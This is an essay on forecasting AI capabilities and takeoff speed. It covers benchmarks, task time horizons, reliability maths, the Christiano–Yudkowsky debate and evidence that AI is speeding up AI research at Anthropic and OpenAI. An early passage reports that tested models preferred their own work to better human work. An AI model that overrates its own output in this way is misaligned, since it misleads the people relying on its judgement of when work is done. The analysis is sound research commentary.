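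A second round in November included the next versions of both models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that no model met the standard for employees on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of an outside contractor at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two had almost equal scores on Epoch's index of ordinary benchmarks. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and keep their first attempt, and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which would make them unreliable judges of when to stop.

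METR's update included similar tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, METR rates the latest models, such as Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from clearly below it a year earlier. The two findings on test design are compatible because a design can be competent without being useful.

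### Running a business and handling objects

Vending-Bench is a simulation in which an agent runs a vending machine business, ordering stock, setting prices and paying its costs over many months of simulated time. Each decision is easy, but Margondai and colleagues report that every model in the original 2025 study had some runs in which it got into a loop of mistakes and never recovered. Results varied widely between runs, and the failures were not clearly related to how much text a model could process at once.

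Those models are several generations old, so their failures are weak evidence of how Fable 5.2 would do. The test is still useful because some runs can end in disaster even when the average result is good, and an owner who gives an agent a real shop gets only one run.

Robots remain much less capable than office software, though the size of the gap depends on the measure. Margondai and colleagues cite Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which reports that robots succeed at 12 percent of real household tasks. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) concludes that robots can perform three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, though mostly in limited settings. A robot that sorts parcels in a tidy warehouse counts towards the larger figure even if it could not work in a family kitchen. Driving and warehouse work are among the jobs most open to robots today, while nursing and general repairs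 are among the least.

Cost is a bigger obstacle. Anthropic finds that robots are cheap enough to compete with people for only 0.3 percent of job tasks, and that this share would take 40 years to reach 10 percent if prices kept falling at their past rate. Better AI could speed this up by designing cheaper robots or making existing ones more useful. In the meantime, an AI whose task requires lifting or repairing something will usually have to hire a person.

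### Why some results are so much stronger

The table shows this unevenness in the scores of a single model, GPT-6 Astra, on several tests. The figures come from the AGI Society, Anthropic, and Hong and colleagues.

| Test | What the model does | Who or what checks the result | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's harness | learns unfamiliar games | the game | 99.9% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | solves research-level mathematics problems | a program | 97.6% |
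| OSWorld 2.0 | operates ordinary computer software | mostly programs | 72.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | completes technical tasks by typing commands | a program | 57.9% |
| Epoch's staff tasks | does research, writing and design | people | 65% of items, no complete task |
| Remote Labor Index | completes freelance projects | people | about 21% |

The model does best on tests where a program can check the answer, and worse where people have to judge the quality of the work. The pattern is not perfect, since the model scored only 57.9 percent on Terminal-Bench, which is checked by a program, and the tests also differ in difficulty. According to Udinmwen, OpenAI's agents likewise passed 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks, even though code is easier to test than most things.

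One explanation for the gap is how companies train models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times, and training strengthens whatever led to success. A program can mark a million attempts at a mathematics problem overnight, but a single choice of research direction may take a year to prove right or wrong. *How to game the METR plot* adds that many of METR's longer tasks involve computer security or machine learning, skills that AI companies deliberately train. If this explanation is right, the gap should close wherever someone finds a reliable way to score open-ended work. The Remote Labor Index offers some support, since adding a second agent as a critic improved the results. But the AI reviewers' errors show how hard it is to build a good scorer.

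Another explanation is that models lack memory and do not learn on the job. Margondai and colleagues note that models in use don't keep learning as people do, and that training them on one new thing after another tends to erase earlier knowledge. An employee who hears in January that the boss dislikes crowded charts will still remember it in June. The jump on ARC-AGI-3 from 62.7 to 99.9 percent suggests that better memory within a task can greatly improve results without any change to the model. But a lack of memory and learning can't be the whole explanation, because Astra had all the information it needed when it mistook a fault in its own experiment for a discovery.

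A third possibility is that some test scores are too high and others too low. Scores on tests graded by a program may be too high, because models have seen similar questions in training or because the program can check only part of what matters. METR finds that agents do worse when people assess their work as a whole. Code can pass every automatic test and still be too messy to use. Scores for office work, however, may be too low when the instructions are vague or the request is impossible.

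These explanations lead to different forecasts. If memory is the main problem, one engineering advance could improve performance on many kinds of work at once. If training is the problem, progress will come field by field as people find ways to score the work in each. If the tests are the problem, better tests will close part of the gap without any change in what the models can do. The rise on the Remote Labor Index from 16.1 to 41.3 percent in four months counts against the view that open-ended work will stay difficult for AI for long, but it doesn't show which explanation is right.

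### Opponents, months and real money

None of these tests includes an opponent who studies the system and changes tactics. A freelance client doesn't rewrite the brief to exploit an agent's habits, and the patrols in a maze don't learn. Mantell and Stewart report that the best models now win the video game Slay the Spire over 90 percent of the time at its basic difficulty, six months after they struggled to win at all. The game takes a good deal of planning, but its monsters follow fixed rules. In a merger negotiation, the other side would look for whatever the AI does worst, and current tests are unlikely to reveal that weakness because no one in them is looking for it.

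The tests are also short. Even a working week is brief compared with the time it takes to found a company or develop a drug, and more time can reverse a result. Margondai and colleagues describe an older comparison on machine-learning research problems. The best agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high as the agents when both had 32 hours. Agents have improved greatly since then, but a lead at one time limit still does not guarantee a lead at another.

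Finally, a failed attempt in these tests has almost no consequences for the agents. In a real business, an early mistake can use up the money or lose the trust that the rest of the plan depends on.

### What a direct test would need

A direct test would give AI systems and human teams the same goals, budgets and legal powers, then compare what they achieved. The two sides might compete for the same contract, or each might have a year to build a business from $100,000. Mustafa Suleyman has proposed testing whether an AI can turn that sum into $1 million. His test would use real money, but it covers only one kind of goal and includes no matched human team.

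The organisers would need to publish a broad list of domains in advance and draw goals from it at random, so that nobody could pick goals that favour the AI. They would also have to say how many experts the AI must beat and which tools they may use. Ideally, they would run the comparison twice, once with people who have no AI and once with people who have the best AI assistants on the market. Opponents should be able to study the system's earlier contests and be rewarded for beating it. Wherever possible, judges should assess the results without knowing which side produced them.

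Luck makes such a test expensive, especially if the AI's lead is narrow. If the AI would win 70 percent of contests in a domain over the long run, the organisers would need about 50 contests to have a good chance of showing that it was really ahead. With 20 domains and $100,000 for each side in each contest, the budgets alone would come to $200 million. If the AI would win 95 percent of the time, they would need only nine contests per domain, for a total of $36 million.

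The length of the test is a harder problem than its cost. If the time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow tenfold during a one-year test, and the result will apply to a system that its developer has already replaced. Shorter contests would give quicker answers but leave out the goals that take a long time, which are the reason to run the test. Organisers could run contests of a few weeks for every new model and a smaller number that last a year.

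They would also be giving a possibly superhuman system money and a reason to outmanoeuvre people. Spending limits, volunteers who know what they have agreed to and a human who approves important actions would reduce the danger. But these restrictions would also affect the score, since a system that has to wait for approval before sending an email might lose to a team it could otherwise beat.

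## How steady improvement can cross a threshold slowly or suddenly

Even if AI improves at a steady pace, it could overtake people gradually, one kind of work after another, or within a few months. Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to ASI: scaling, new methods, collectives of AIs, and self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up AI research. Developers can pursue all four at once. Self-improvement could change the pace of the other three, so setting it aside makes it easier to see what steady progress would look like.

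### Scaling, new methods and collectives

Scaling means training larger models on more data with more computing power. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, so a method that needs half as much computing power for the same result doubles effective compute. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year hardware provides 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, spending on computing grows 2.5-fold, and algorithms become three times as efficient. The product is 11.25, which they round down to tenfold growth in effective compute a year. Models have improved fairly predictably as effective compute has grown, so scaling is the route most likely to bring smooth progress. But nobody knows how much each further tenfold increase will improve models' abilities.

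New methods are harder to forecast. One recent example is reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later reasoning model o3. The two had roughly the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, but GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of capabilities and o3 scored 149. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that progress on three of four measures became faster around the time reasoning models arrived. The exception was a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools.

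A group can become more capable without its members improving. A company that has finished training a model can start thousands of copies within days, as OpenAI did with its 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem. Genewein and colleagues think it would be hard to deny that millions of fast, human-level systems working together amounted to ASI. An AI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee, so the organisation would need fewer layers of management. A group could cross the threshold quickly by adding copies, because their number depends largely on money. But extra copies help much less with work that cannot be divided, and it is unclear how much a group of near-identical models gains from working together.

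Underlying progress may not be smooth either. In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss had fallen 7.1 times faster since February 2026 than before. A forum comment, *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that two years of ordinary research then took effect at once.

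Two broader indices of capability show no such break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use extra output, such as longer reasoning. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) adds that pretraining loss doesn't capture anything a model learns from reinforcement learning. So loss can change suddenly while measured ability stays on its earlier trend, and ability can jump with little change in loss, as happened with o3.

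### Small gains in reliability

Suppose a task consists of n steps, any mistake ruins it, and each step succeeds with probability p, whatever happened before. The whole task then succeeds with probability pⁿ. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this to work out the longest task that a system can complete with a success rate of s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

| Chance that each step succeeds | Steps at even odds of success | Chance of finishing a 1,000-step project |
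|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 | 0.004% |
| 0.999 | 693 | 37% |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 90% |

Accuracy on a single step rises by less than one percentage point from the first row to the last. A test of single steps would show almost no progress, even though the project's chance of success rose from almost nothing to fairly high.

The faster errors become rarer, the more sudden the change is. If the error rate halved every 3.6 months, matching the recent doubling time of METR's time horizon, success on any long task would rise from 10 to 90 percent in about 16 months. Success on a task ten times as long would rise the same way about a year later. With steady improvement, AI would therefore become reliable at any one task fairly quickly, but would take years to become reliable across tasks of very different lengths.

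Real agents can also correct mistakes. An agent that gets 99 percent of steps right and corrects nine-tenths of its errors is as reliable as one that gets 99.9 percent right and corrects none. A model that learned to check its work could therefore cut its rate of uncorrected errors tenfold in a single release.

Something similar happened when reasoning models arrived. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, then named words from the list and asked for a running total of their numbers. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. DeepSeek-V3, answering without written reasoning, could not complete even four additions in one turn. Its reasoning version, R1, completed over 100, and GPT-5 completed over 2,100. Adding small numbers is far simpler than most work, so these figures would not carry over to a merger. But they show that a new method can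 greatly extend the length of task a model can finish, even when the model could already do every step.

### Whether agents fail at a constant rate

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to METR's tasks. In this model, an agent has a fixed chance of failing for each minute that the task would take a person. Its success rate therefore halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount. That amount is the agent's half-life, and it equals the 50 percent time horizon. This would explain why an agent that can do a day's work cannot do two days' work just by continuing for a second day. If it has a 50 percent chance of completing one day's work, it has only a 25 percent chance of completing two.

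The model predicts that an agent's 80 percent horizon is 0.32 times its 50 percent horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. Human results fit the model less well. People succeeded at about half of tasks lasting an hour and a half, so with a constant failure rate they would succeed at about 6 percent of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded at more than 20 percent.

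Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the hypothesis in February 2026, after a new analysis found that every model's success fell off more slowly on long tasks than a constant rate allows. The analysis used the curve

P(success) = exp(−(t/λ)^k),

where t is the length of the task, λ sets the scale, and k = 1 gives a constant failure rate. The best fit was about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. METR's own curve fits about equally well. For an agent with a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours, the three curves give very different results at the extremes:

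| Curve | Longest task with 99% success | Success on a 400-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 35 minutes | 0.1% |
| Falling failure rate (k = 0.6) | 2 minutes | 6% |
| METR's curve | 24 minutes | 9% |

The failure rate may only appear to fall with task length because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose an agent fails at a constant low rate throughout half of all tasks and at a constant high rate throughout the other half. Nearly all its successes on long tasks will be on the easier half, so the average failure rate will seem to fall with length even though it is constant within every task. Real tasks do differ this much. METR reports that on tasks close to GPT-5's time horizon, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

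*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that curves of this kind cannot rule out a failure rate that rises during a task. Zhao also tested a small model, Qwen3-8B, on chains of arithmetic. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in 573 of 800 when the same steps began a 48-step task. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt seemed to account for most of the difference. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) found that accuracy per step across nine older models fell from 0.58 in the first third of a long run to 0.44 in the last third.

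The constant-rate model is useful for rough calculations, but it does not fit the data well. The uncertainty is greatest when the work must be very reliable. An AI company could know its agent's 50 percent horizon exactly and still not know whether to let the agent work unsupervised for two minutes or half an hour.

### Four fast stages and one slow one

A project can also speed up suddenly because its slowest part holds back everything else. Suppose a company takes 500 days to develop a product in five stages of 100 days each. Every year, AI takes over one more stage and does it 100 times faster.

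| Stages that AI has taken over | Days for the whole project | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 1 |
| 1 | 401 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 302 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 203 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 104 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 100 |

The first four years bring a 4.8-fold gain, and the fifth brings a further 21-fold gain, although AI advances no more that year than in each of the previous four. Someone who extended the trend from the first four years would badly underestimate the gain in the fifth.

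The late jump happens only if the last stage speeds up all at once. If AI first made that stage twice as fast, the project would take 54 days, and if it then made the stage ten times as fast, 14 days. The overall speed-up would pass through 9 and 36 on its way to 100. The last stage is likely to speed up gradually where AI can help a person work faster. A sudden speed-up is more likely where a person has to do the whole stage until AI is good enough to do it alone. For example, a company might have its lawyers read every line of the contracts an AI writes until the error rate fell below some limit, then stop reading most of the contracts. A small gain in accuracy that brought the error rate below that limit would remove weeks of work.

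Weak links that thinking can't shorten, such as the two-year wait in the heart drug trial, can delay the jump indefinitely. Companies can avoid some weak links by choosing products that don't need the slow stage, which would spread the gains over a longer period. But Genewein and colleagues expect the tasks that still need people to become economic bottlenecks, which increases the pressure to automate them. The last stage would then get much more money and attention than the first four did.

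This mechanism suggests that AI will approach the threshold slowly and then jump late, at least for projects in which every stage is essential. Modest economic effects are therefore weak evidence that AI is far from the threshold. In year four of the example, AI is already 100 times faster than people at four-fifths of the work.

### Abilities that seem to appear from nowhere

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities of large language models, which appear in larger models but not smaller ones and can't be predicted by extending the trend from the smaller models. In arithmetic, for instance, scores stayed close to zero across a wide range of model sizes, then rose sharply in larger models. If dangerous abilities appeared in the same way, developers might get no warning.

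A year later, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of these jumps came from the scoring method. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and the test gives credit only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right half the time scores 3 percent. At 80 percent per digit it scores 33 percent, and at 95 percent it scores 77 percent. The model improves steadily, but the score stays near zero and then climbs. When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the sudden gains in arithmetic largely became smooth ones. They also produced apparent emergence in image-recognition networks just by choosing a stricter measure.

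Later work supported part of the original claim. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found tasks on which models did no better than guessing until their pretraining loss fell below a certain level, even when the scoring gave partial credit. That same year, Charlie Snell and colleagues showed that extra training on a task could make an ability appear in smaller models, which let them predict when it would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computing. An ability can therefore appear abruptly and still be partly predictable.

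The dispute matters less for real goals than for forecasting. Customers and courts often give no partial credit. A contract with one fatal clause is void even if the other 99 are excellent, and an attempt to break into a bank's computers either succeeds or fails. In such cases the jump is real because only the all-or-nothing result matters. People can use finer measurements to see the jump coming, though not to remove it.

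### How long AI took to cross the human range

The time AI takes to go from well below experts to above them has fallen from decades to about a year in some domains.

| Domain | Earlier level | Later level | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1967: a program plays in human tournaments at the level of a modest club player | 1997: Deep Blue beats the world champion, Garry Kasparov | 30 years |
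| Go | 1998: a strong amateur beats a leading program after giving it a 29-stone head start | 2016: AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world | 18 years |
| Graduate-level science questions | late 2023: the best model scores 39%, against 65% for experts | about a year later: models score above the experts | about 1 year |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025: about 5% | September 2026: 97.6% | 14 months |

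The rows have different starting points, so the times are not exactly comparable. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems written by mathematicians, and its percentages are shares of problems solved, not positions within a range of human scores. The rise looks steep partly because the problems are all very hard, so once models can solve one, they are likely to solve many others soon afterwards.

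Chess engines improved fairly steadily for decades, much as in the scaling route, but the result most people remember changed from one year to the next. Kasparov beat Deep Blue in 1996 and lost to an improved version in 1997. Progress in Go was less even, and it shows what a new method can add to scaling. In 2013, a leading program still needed a four-stone head start to beat a professional. Two years later, AlphaGo, which combined search with neural networks, beat the European champion without a head start.

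Margondai and colleagues conclude that recent threshold crossings have repeatedly taken one to two years, at least on well-specified, scorable tasks. They trust results from outside examiners most. In 2024, Google DeepMind's systems earned 28 of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a silver-medal score, but they needed days of computing and experts to translate the problems into formal language. In 2025, Gemini Deep Think earned 35 points and an officially certified gold, working in ordinary language within the human time limit.

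### One domain or the slowest of many

To be broadly superhuman, AI must outperform people in nearly all domains, so it could overtake them quickly in each one and still reach the overall threshold slowly. If it overtook people in every domain at about the same time, the overall transition would be about as fast as in a single domain, and might take a year or two. If the dates were far apart, the timing would depend on the slowest domains.

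METR has found that AI is improving at broadly similar rates in different domains but is at very different levels in them. It expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. If one domain's horizon is 1,000 times shorter than another's and both double every 3.6 months, the first domain is about three years behind. At the older doubling time of seven months, it would be almost six years behind.

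The delay could be longer if AI also improves more slowly in its weaker domains, which may happen where success is hard to score or the work needs robots. But an advance that helps in many domains at once, such as better memory, would bring the dates when AI passes humans in each domain closer together.

The date of the crossing can depend as much on what "nearly all" means as on how fast AI improves. Suppose AI overtakes people in 18 of 20 domains within two years, in the nineteenth after five years and in the last after ten. A 90 percent standard puts the crossing at year two, a 95 percent standard at year five, and a standard without exceptions at year ten. For work done on a computer, the evidence favours a crossing spread over several years, with AI overtaking people in many domains at around the same time and in a few domains later. The full range of real-world goals would probably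 take longer, because some of them require robots.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky on continuity

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, made the best-known case for a continuous takeoff in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. He argued that before anyone builds an AI with an enormous effect on the world, somebody will build a slightly worse one with a slightly smaller effect, because many people are trying to make useful AI and will soon make any easy improvement. He concluded that the world will already be changing rapidly when the most powerful systems arrive.

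Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. This is still fast by ordinary standards, since a doubling takes about 23 years at 3 percent annual growth.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's main counterexample is human evolution. Humans and chimpanzees diverged only several million years ago, and their brains have a broadly similar structure, though the human brain is about three times the size. Yet humans have travelled to the Moon, and chimpanzees now depend largely on humans for their survival. What humans and their relatives could achieve did not increase gradually with their mental ability. Yudkowsky infers that a modest change in the design of a mind can produce an enormous change in what it achieves, and that the same could happen with AI.

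Christiano replied that evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving and reproducing in their environment, not for producing technology. Abilities that would have helped them build on one another's discoveries had little value until several were in place. AI developers, by contrast, select for usefulness at every stage, so they should find the useful intermediate versions that evolution passed over. This weakens the analogy considerably, but it still has some force because developers also select for what they can measure, such as test scores and sales, and may miss an ability that matters only in combination with others. The last ability in the five-stage project is an example, since it is worth far more once the other four are in place.

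Yudkowsky also doubts that weaker versions of a technology must have large effects before a powerful version arrives. The gliders and failed machines that came before the Wright brothers' aeroplane did not carry any passengers across the Atlantic. And if regulations keep weaker AI out of hospitals and building sites, AI may have little effect on the economy until a system can get round such obstacles. A defender of continuity can answer that few people were investing in flight in 1903, whereas AI now has thousands of researchers and receives hundreds of billions of dollars each year. Large, crowded industries leave fewer big improvements for one group to find suddenly.

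Christiano also gave an AI an 8 percent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16 percent. An AI did win gold in 2025, which slightly favours Yudkowsky's view. But another system had reached silver a year earlier, so the result is better evidence that both men underestimated the pace of progress than that progress is discontinuous.

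AI progress since then has mostly followed Christiano's pattern. Weaker agents came first and found paying users. Scores on the Remote Labor Index rose steeply, but each system had a recognisable predecessor. Yudkowsky's argument is about what happens when the last missing ability arrives, so the record of systems that still lack some abilities can't settle it.

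## AI systems that speed up AI research

The pace of AI progress may change once AI systems do much of the research behind better AI. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion rested on this possibility, which Genewein and colleagues call self-improvement. For decades people could argue about it only in theory, but in 2026 evidence began to come from inside AI companies. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) used this figure to estimate how much faster they now work.

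### A model of the loop

The loop has four steps.

1. Researchers find a better way to build or run models, so the same chips now do more.
2. The company uses the gain to put more AI researchers to work, or better ones.
3. They do more research in a month than the company could do before.
4. The easy ideas go first, so the next improvement takes more research than the last.

Progress speeds up if the amount of research grows faster than the difficulty. To make this exact, let A be software efficiency, meaning how much capability a company gets from a given amount of computing, and let R be cumulative research input, meaning all the research done so far. Then r is the number of times A doubles when R doubles once:

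A ∝ Rʳ.

Assume that AIs do all the research, that the company's stock of chips stays fixed, and that each doubling of software efficiency doubles the amount of research done per month. With r at 1.47, each doubling takes 1.6 times as much research as the one before. Twice the workforce gets through 1.6 times the work in 0.8 of the time. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last, so progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. If the first doubling takes six months, the differences soon become very large:

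| r | Research needed, relative to the last doubling | Time needed, relative to the last doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 | 1.6 | 0.8 | about 27 months |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 60 months |
| 0.76 | 2.5 | 1.25 | about 200 months |

Ten doublings make the software about 1,000 times as efficient. The tenth doubling takes less than a month in the top row and almost four years in the bottom row. If r stayed at 1.47 forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into 30 months, which is impossible, so r has to fall at some point, but the model doesn't predict when.

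Bostrom put the same idea as a ratio in *Superintelligence*:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the skilled effort put into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. In the top row of the table, effort doubles each round while recalcitrance per doubling grows 1.6-fold, so the ratio of effort to recalcitrance keeps rising. Bostrom's formula doesn't specify how fast recalcitrance grows, and r is a way to measure it.

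Measuring r is difficult because people disagree about what counts as research input. Genewein and colleagues estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, which is about 1.6 doublings. That makes r about 1.6 if research input doubles each year, or about 0.8 if it quadruples. A company that doubled its research staff and quadrupled its computing for experiments in a year could get either figure, depending on which it counted.

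### Experiments and computing power

Researchers need computing power because most ideas for training a model fail, and they have to test them on chips to find out which. Without chips for experiments, even a million AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting.

Economists often describe such cases with a formula in which labour and equipment can partly replace each other. If they matter equally,

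research effort = √(labour × computing for experiments).

Doubling the labour while computing stays fixed then raises effort by only 1.41 times. In the top row of the table, each doubling needs 1.6 times as much research as the last, so it now takes 1.13 times as long. Ten doublings therefore take about 111 months instead of 27. Under this formula, the loop accelerates only if r is above 2.

Better software can partly offset the shortage by reducing the computing each experiment needs, so a test that needed 1,000 chips last year might need 500 this year. If the computing needed for every experiment fell at that rate, the supply for experiments would in effect grow along with labour, and the original table would apply again. But some methods show their value only in very large models, so a company can't test them on small ones.

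### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence of how much AI already speeds up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, ending on 29 October. They interviewed staff about fifteen times and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

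The main published measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one number. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its rivals.

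METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, but thought that things other than AI had probably helped to start it in late 2025. METR also found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers told it of "signs of life" there.

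Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and according to METR it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the material could help other developers move faster. The missing parts include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement) reports that METR saw no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. Estimating r would require the analysis behind that conclusion, which Anthropic withheld.

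Anthropic's own earlier account was more reserved. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

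### Other explanations for the doubling

Benchmark scores are clearly rising faster than before, but the cause is harder to establish. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived and coding agents were still too weak to explain the change. Anthropic's models didn't begin to improve faster until late 2025. Each company's progress therefore sped up once, by a similar factor, and the two increases don't amount to a fourfold speedup across the industry. Perhaps Anthropic benefited from large-scale reasoning training a year later than OpenAI.

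dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found another pattern that fits. Anthropic's scores may have jumped when it introduced its larger Mythos models, then grown at 1.63 times the earlier rate. In that case a bigger model explains part of the gain, and AI's help with research explains a smaller part than METR's 1.9 suggests.

METR saw internal evidence about the causes that neither commentator could see, which is a reason to take its guess of 80 percent seriously, but the guess is still a small team's judgement about one company. The explanations also imply different future scores. A one-off gain from reasoning training would leave Anthropic's scores rising along a straight line, steeper than before, whereas a feedback loop with r well above 1 should make the line bend upwards again in 2027 without any new kind of training to explain it.

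Tom Davidson, who studies the economics of AI automation, argues in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that the doubling matters whether or not AI has driven the recent gains. He divides the loop into three links: better models supply more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better models. If AI has driven the gains, the first link is stronger than he used to think. If it has not, people's existing efforts produced more progress than expected, so the third link is stronger.

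### Why doubling progress takes far more than double the labour

If AI causes most of the doubling, it must make researchers much more than twice as productive. Cotra works this out in three steps.

A model's capability depends on both algorithms, which researchers improve, and training compute, which has kept growing at its usual pace. If algorithms and compute each used to contribute half of all progress, algorithms must now improve three times as fast to double the overall rate. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about how much of the speedup is due to AI.

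If labour and experimental computing matter equally, as in the square-root formula, and computing has not sped up, labour has to increase by a factor of four to nine to make research two to three times faster.

The last step in Cotra's estimate accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ones sooner, so a company needs more and more labour just to maintain its new pace. Cotra roughly estimates a tenfold gain in labour, close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff report when asked informally. A team of ten rarely gets ten times as much done as one person, so Cotra compares the gain to extra time rather than extra people, as if every researcher had ten days for each day that passes.

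The result depends heavily on the middle step. If labour counted for 70 percent of research effort instead of half, a threefold gain in algorithms would need only 4.8 times the labour. Kwa starts from the eightfold growth in code and finds that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher gets done. This assumes each line of code is as useful as before, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion. Coding is only part of research, and as it gets faster, the other parts increasingly limit the overall gain.

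A tenfold gain also implies that work only people can do took up no more than a tenth of a researcher's time to begin with, because a larger share would have kept the gain below tenfold. Once AI can do the other nine-tenths almost instantly, the pace of progress depends on how fast people do the remaining tenth. This is the same problem of a slow last stage, here inside an AI company.

### OpenAI's pretraining record

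OpenAI has also released data that support the same conclusion. In November, its chief scientist, Pachocki, argued that most of an AI system's intelligence comes from training it to predict a huge body of text, and that the field should track how well systems make these predictions. The measure is log-perplexity, another name for pretraining loss, so lower is better. OpenAI measured it on a sample of its own code.

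overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures. If they are natural logarithms, as is usual, they correspond to these typical probabilities for the correct next piece of text:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct next piece |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began to produce major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
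| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

The differences look small, but a model makes such a prediction at every step of a long proof or program.

Cotra and Denain, working with Tom Cunningham, fitted OpenAI's record, excluding an internal model, with two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss fell by 0.022 a year before then and by 0.156 a year afterwards. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the old rate, but takes about five months at the new one. Under ordinary scaling laws, one would have expected the decline to slow.

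Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) gives several reasons for caution. The sample of code is small, and Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how its models divide text into pieces, which may make their figures hard to compare. The measure also leaves out reasoning. GPT-5.2 was far more capable than GPT-4, which was nearly three years older, yet the two models had almost the same loss.

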